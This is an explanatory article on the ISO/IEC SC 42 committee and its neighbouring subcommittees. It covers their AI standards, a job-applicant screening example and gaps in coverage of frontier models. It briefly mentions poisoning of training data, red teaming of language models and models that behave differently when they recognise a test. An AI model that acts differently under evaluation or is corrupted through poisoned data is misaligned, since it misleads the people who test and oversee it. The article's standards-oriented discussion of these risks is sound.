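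ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 has 49 participating countries, slightly more than JTC 1 itself, and over 800 experts, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). By September 2025 it had published 40 documents and was working on 61 others.

Under the scope set out by ISO, SC 42 leads JTC 1's programme on AI, which mostly means writing general standards that apply to any AI system. It also guides other committees in JTC 1, ISO and the IEC that apply AI in their own fields. For example, ISO's committee for lifts and escalators has a liaison with SC 42, which can advise it but cannot give it orders. If the lift committee wanted a standard on using AI to predict breakdowns, it could take its vocabulary and its approach to risk from SC 42 and add requirements specific to lifts.

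### SC 42's own working groups

SC 42 has five working groups of its own. The countries in the table are those of the convenors in September 2025.

| Group | Subject | Convenor | Example of its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundational standards | Ireland | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI in an organisation |
| WG 2 | Data | United States | ISO/IEC 5259, a series on data quality |
| WG 3 | Trustworthiness | Ireland | ISO/IEC TS 12791, on reducing unwanted bias |
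| WG 4 | Use cases and applications | Japan | ISO/IEC TR 24030, a collection of over 185 uses of AI |
| WG 5 | Computational approaches | China | ISO/IEC TS 4213, on measuring how well a model classifies things |

ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 published in December 2023, is the best known of these. Its requirements are mostly for organisations that develop or use AI, rather than for the AI itself. The organisation must decide which of its activities the standard will cover, adopt a policy and make particular people responsible. It must then assess the risks of its AI systems, decide how to deal with them, and consider how each system could affect individuals and society. An annex lists possible safeguards, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out. It must then monitor the results, audit itself and correct what goes wrong.

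The standard does not specify how accurate a model must be or which uses are unacceptable. An organisation could meet the standard with a mediocre model, as long as it had identified the model's weaknesses and dealt with them under its own policy.

Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001. SC 42 added two companion standards in 2025. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects people, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July, sets requirements for those auditors.

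### Groups that SC 42 shares with other committees

SC 42 now has six active joint working groups, more than it has working groups of its own. The first joint group, with SC 40, wrote ISO/IEC 38507, and SC 42 closed the group in April 2022 after the standard came out. According to iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/JWG 1*, the standard helps an organisation's governing body, such as a company's board, to "enable and govern" the use of AI. It applies to organisations of any size, including public bodies.

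JWG 2, a joint working group of SC 42 and SC 7, deals with testing AI systems. It plans a series, ISO/IEC 42119, which the *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) describes as a joint initiative for both people who work on AI and professional testers. The group's two existing projects, an overview of testing AI systems and a document on verification and validation, became parts 2 and 3.

JWG 3 works on health with ISO/TC 215, the health informatics committee. SC 42's plan says that SC 42 administers the group, but ISO's more recent list places it under TC 215, so TC 215 probably runs it now. According to ISO's catalogue, the group's report on applications of AI in health informatics, ISO/IEC TR 18988, had reached the approval stage by June 2026.

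The other four groups are newer:

- **JWG 4** (2023) works with the IEC's SC 65A on functional safety, for example whether an AI system can reliably stop a machine before it injures someone. It is writing the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series.
- **JWG 5** (2024) works with ISO/TC 37, the committee for language and terminology, on how to define and evaluate language-processing tasks.
- **JWG 6** works with CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment, on a framework for schemes that check AI systems. SC 42 backed the group in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), and the project is now ISO/IEC 42007.
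- **JWG 7** works with ISO/TC 68, the committee for financial services, on which AI standards the industry needs.

### What the other subcommittees contribute

Four other subcommittees matter to almost any organisation that uses AI, although none of them works mainly on AI. Their work applies because AI systems are software that handles data and often runs in someone else's data centre.

**SC 7** writes standards for software engineering, including the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series on testing. The newest proposal in the series is part 16, an ontology of software testing, which formally describes the terms and how they relate. ISO (2026) put it to a vote in July, closing on 29 September. SC 42 also builds on SC 7's older work. For example, ISO/IEC 5259-2 extends ISO/IEC 25012, a general model of data quality, to machine learning.

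**SC 27** (security and privacy) has published ISO/IEC 27001 and its privacy counterpart, ISO/IEC 27701, which apply to AI systems as well as others. It has also been writing guidance specifically for AI, ISO/IEC 27090 on security threats and ISO/IEC 27091 on privacy, both of which were still drafts in 2025.

**SC 38** (cloud computing) has published the ISO/IEC 19086 series on service level agreements, the part of a cloud contract that states what the provider promises. Most of the issues it covers, such as availability and what happens to the data when the contract ends, also apply to hosted AI models, though the series is not about AI.

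**SC 40** contributed to ISO/IEC 38507 and writes the general IT governance standards that underlie it. One of these, ISO/IEC 38502, provides a framework and model for governance. It was a new proposal in July 2026, and the vote was due to close on 23 October.

Several other groups deal with AI at the edges of their subjects:

- **SC 32** writes the SQL standards for databases, which organisations can use to store and select training data.
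- **SC 37** covers biometrics such as face recognition, where most current systems use machine learning.
- **SC 39** shares an advisory group with SC 42 on the environmental costs of AI and on how AI could help with sustainability.
- **SC 41** covers connected sensors and digital twins, which can supply AI systems with data.
- **SC 44** covers consumer privacy by design, and SC 42 was already planning to work with it before the management boards had approved it.
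- **WG 13** deals with the trustworthiness of IT in general, while SC 42's WG 3 concentrates on AI. It may be less active now, since ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists the other three working groups at the São Paulo plenary but not WG 13.

### An example: screening job applicants

If a retailer ranks job applicants using a model that it trained on records of its past hiring decisions and that a cloud provider hosts, no single standard covers the whole system.

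| What the retailer needs | Responsible group | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Management of the system and its risks | SC 42/WG 1 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Data quality | SC 42/WG 2 | ISO/IEC 5259 series |
| Testing | JWG 2 (SC 42 and SC 7) | ISO/IEC 42119 series |
| Security | SC 27 | ISO/IEC 27001 |
| Privacy | SC 27 | ISO/IEC 27701 |
| Cloud contract | SC 38 | ISO/IEC 19086 series |
| Board oversight | JWG 1 (SC 42 and SC 40), now closed | ISO/IEC 38507 |

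The board would first use ISO/IEC 38507 to decide whether a model should rank people at all and who is responsible for the result. Managers would then use ISO/IEC 42001 to organise the work and ISO/IEC 42005 to consider what happens to an applicant the model wrongly ranks last.

The data is probably the hardest part. If the retailer's managers used to favour applicants from certain schools, the model will learn that preference from their decisions. ISO/IEC 5259-4 covers the labelling of training data, which here means the record of who got the job. China led the development of this standard. In *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026), an official at a Chinese standards institute says that EU bodies have adopted the standard as a technical reference for assessing AI compliance, but the article does not name the bodies.

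The retailer may have to wait for a testing standard, because SC 42 had published no part of the 42119 series by September 2025. In the meantime, the retailer could use TS 4213 to measure the model's errors and TS 12791 to find ways to reduce its bias.

Some of these standards overlap. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 both require a risk assessment and internal audits. SC 42 aligned its standard with SC 27's approach, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1, so the retailer can run one set of procedures for both.

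Attacks on the model are harder to assign to one subcommittee. If somebody slips false records into the training data, the retailer has a security problem, which belongs to SC 27, and a data quality problem, which belongs to SC 42. The two subcommittees have an "enhanced liaison" for such questions. In October 2019, SC 42 set up an ad hoc group to work with SC 27 and has renewed it several times, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. Each subcommittee can comment on the other's drafts before they are final, so the two can divide a subject or at least avoid contradicting each other.

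Liaison between SC 42 and SC 7 has not ruled out overlapping work on testing. In April 2024, SC 42 discussed a possible part 16 of SC 7's testing series. It asked for JWG 2 to develop the part if it went ahead, and offered to let SC 7 maintain it afterwards (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). But the proposal for part 16 that went to a vote in July 2026 names SC 7's WG 26 as the developer, though the number may have been reassigned to a different project by then. Even so, JWG 2 had an ontology for software testing on its roadmap in 2025, so JWG 2 and WG 26 could both end up describing the same terms.

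SC 42 could not stop this through liaison alone. Countries that belong to both subcommittees could raise the matter in SC 7, and JTC 1 could change the subcommittees' scopes. A joint group is the stronger solution in practice because experts from both subcommittees write one text together.

### How far do the standards cover the most capable models?

SC 42's general standards apply to the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, as well as to simpler systems such as a retailer's ranking model. A company that trains a general-purpose model can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001. Work specifically on these models is newer, and much of it is unfinished.

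In the year to September 2025, SC 42 added projects on the risks of generative AI, guidance for its applications, the quality of the data it produces, and the reporting of AI incidents. It has also been amending older standards to cover generative AI. ISO/IEC TS 8200, from April 2024, is probably the published document closest to the problem of losing control of an AI system. It gives a framework for making automated AI systems controllable, which includes being able to observe a system's state and change it.

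Testing has become a higher priority. The 2024 plan included a possible document on red teaming large language models, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave. In April 2026 Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would cover red teaming and benchmarks for generative AI.

China's proposed guide to generative AI risks covers deepfakes and, according to 王 and 曹, the "poisoning" of models, in which an attacker corrupts a model, for instance through its training data. They call the guide the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI, though whether it was first depends on what counts as governance. It is most likely the generative AI risk project that SC 42 already had in 2025, so the regulator's announcement in November 2026 probably does not mean that new work has begun. As a guide, it would recommend measures rather than require them.

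There are still large gaps in coverage. SC 42's 2025 plan does not describe all 61 projects, but none of those it describes is specifically about models that help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, or models that behave differently when they recognise a test. The plan mentions artificial general intelligence once, as a "potential" topic for WG 5 in five years or more. SC 42 may have started relevant work since the plan was written.

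The argument that SC 42 is too slow is based mainly on its own record. It set up an advisory group on a management standard in October 2019, approved the project a year later and published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. ChatGPT came out while experts were still drafting the standard. ISO/IEC 42005 was published about three years after the decision to hold a vote on it. SC 42 published eight documents in the year to September 2025. At that rate, its 61 open projects would take more than seven years, although the pace should rise because many of them are recent and will move closer to publication. A standard on generative AI risks that was started in 2025 might not appear until 2028.

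The companies with the most relevant knowledge are arguably not well represented as a group in SC 42. ISO lists 26 outside organisations with category A liaisons to the subcommittee, including the Partnership on AI and MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. The list does not include the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, though employees of the forum's members can still take part through national bodies.

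Defenders of SC 42 can reply that its job is to write standards that others can build on. Potter (2025), in *Watching the Shift*, argues that its work now underpins the governance and assurance frameworks that other technical committees have to take into account. General standards also stay useful for longer. ISO/IEC 42001 did not need a new edition for each new model, because it requires organisations to keep reassessing their own risks. A detailed test written in 2023 would probably be useless for the models of 2026. SC 42 can also change its priorities. In September 2025 it had reserved the number 42119-8 for a document on systems that keep learning, which was at least five years away. Seven months later, the number had gone to Singapore's proposal on generative AI.

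This reply works better for the retailer than for a frontier developer. ISO/IEC 42001 lets each organisation decide how much risk it will accept. If the retailer accepts too much, the harm falls mostly on its applicants, and employment law may set a limit. A frontier developer could meet the same standard while accepting risks to the general public that many people would reject. A common method for testing generative AI would let outsiders compare developers' results, though it would not settle how much risk is acceptable either.
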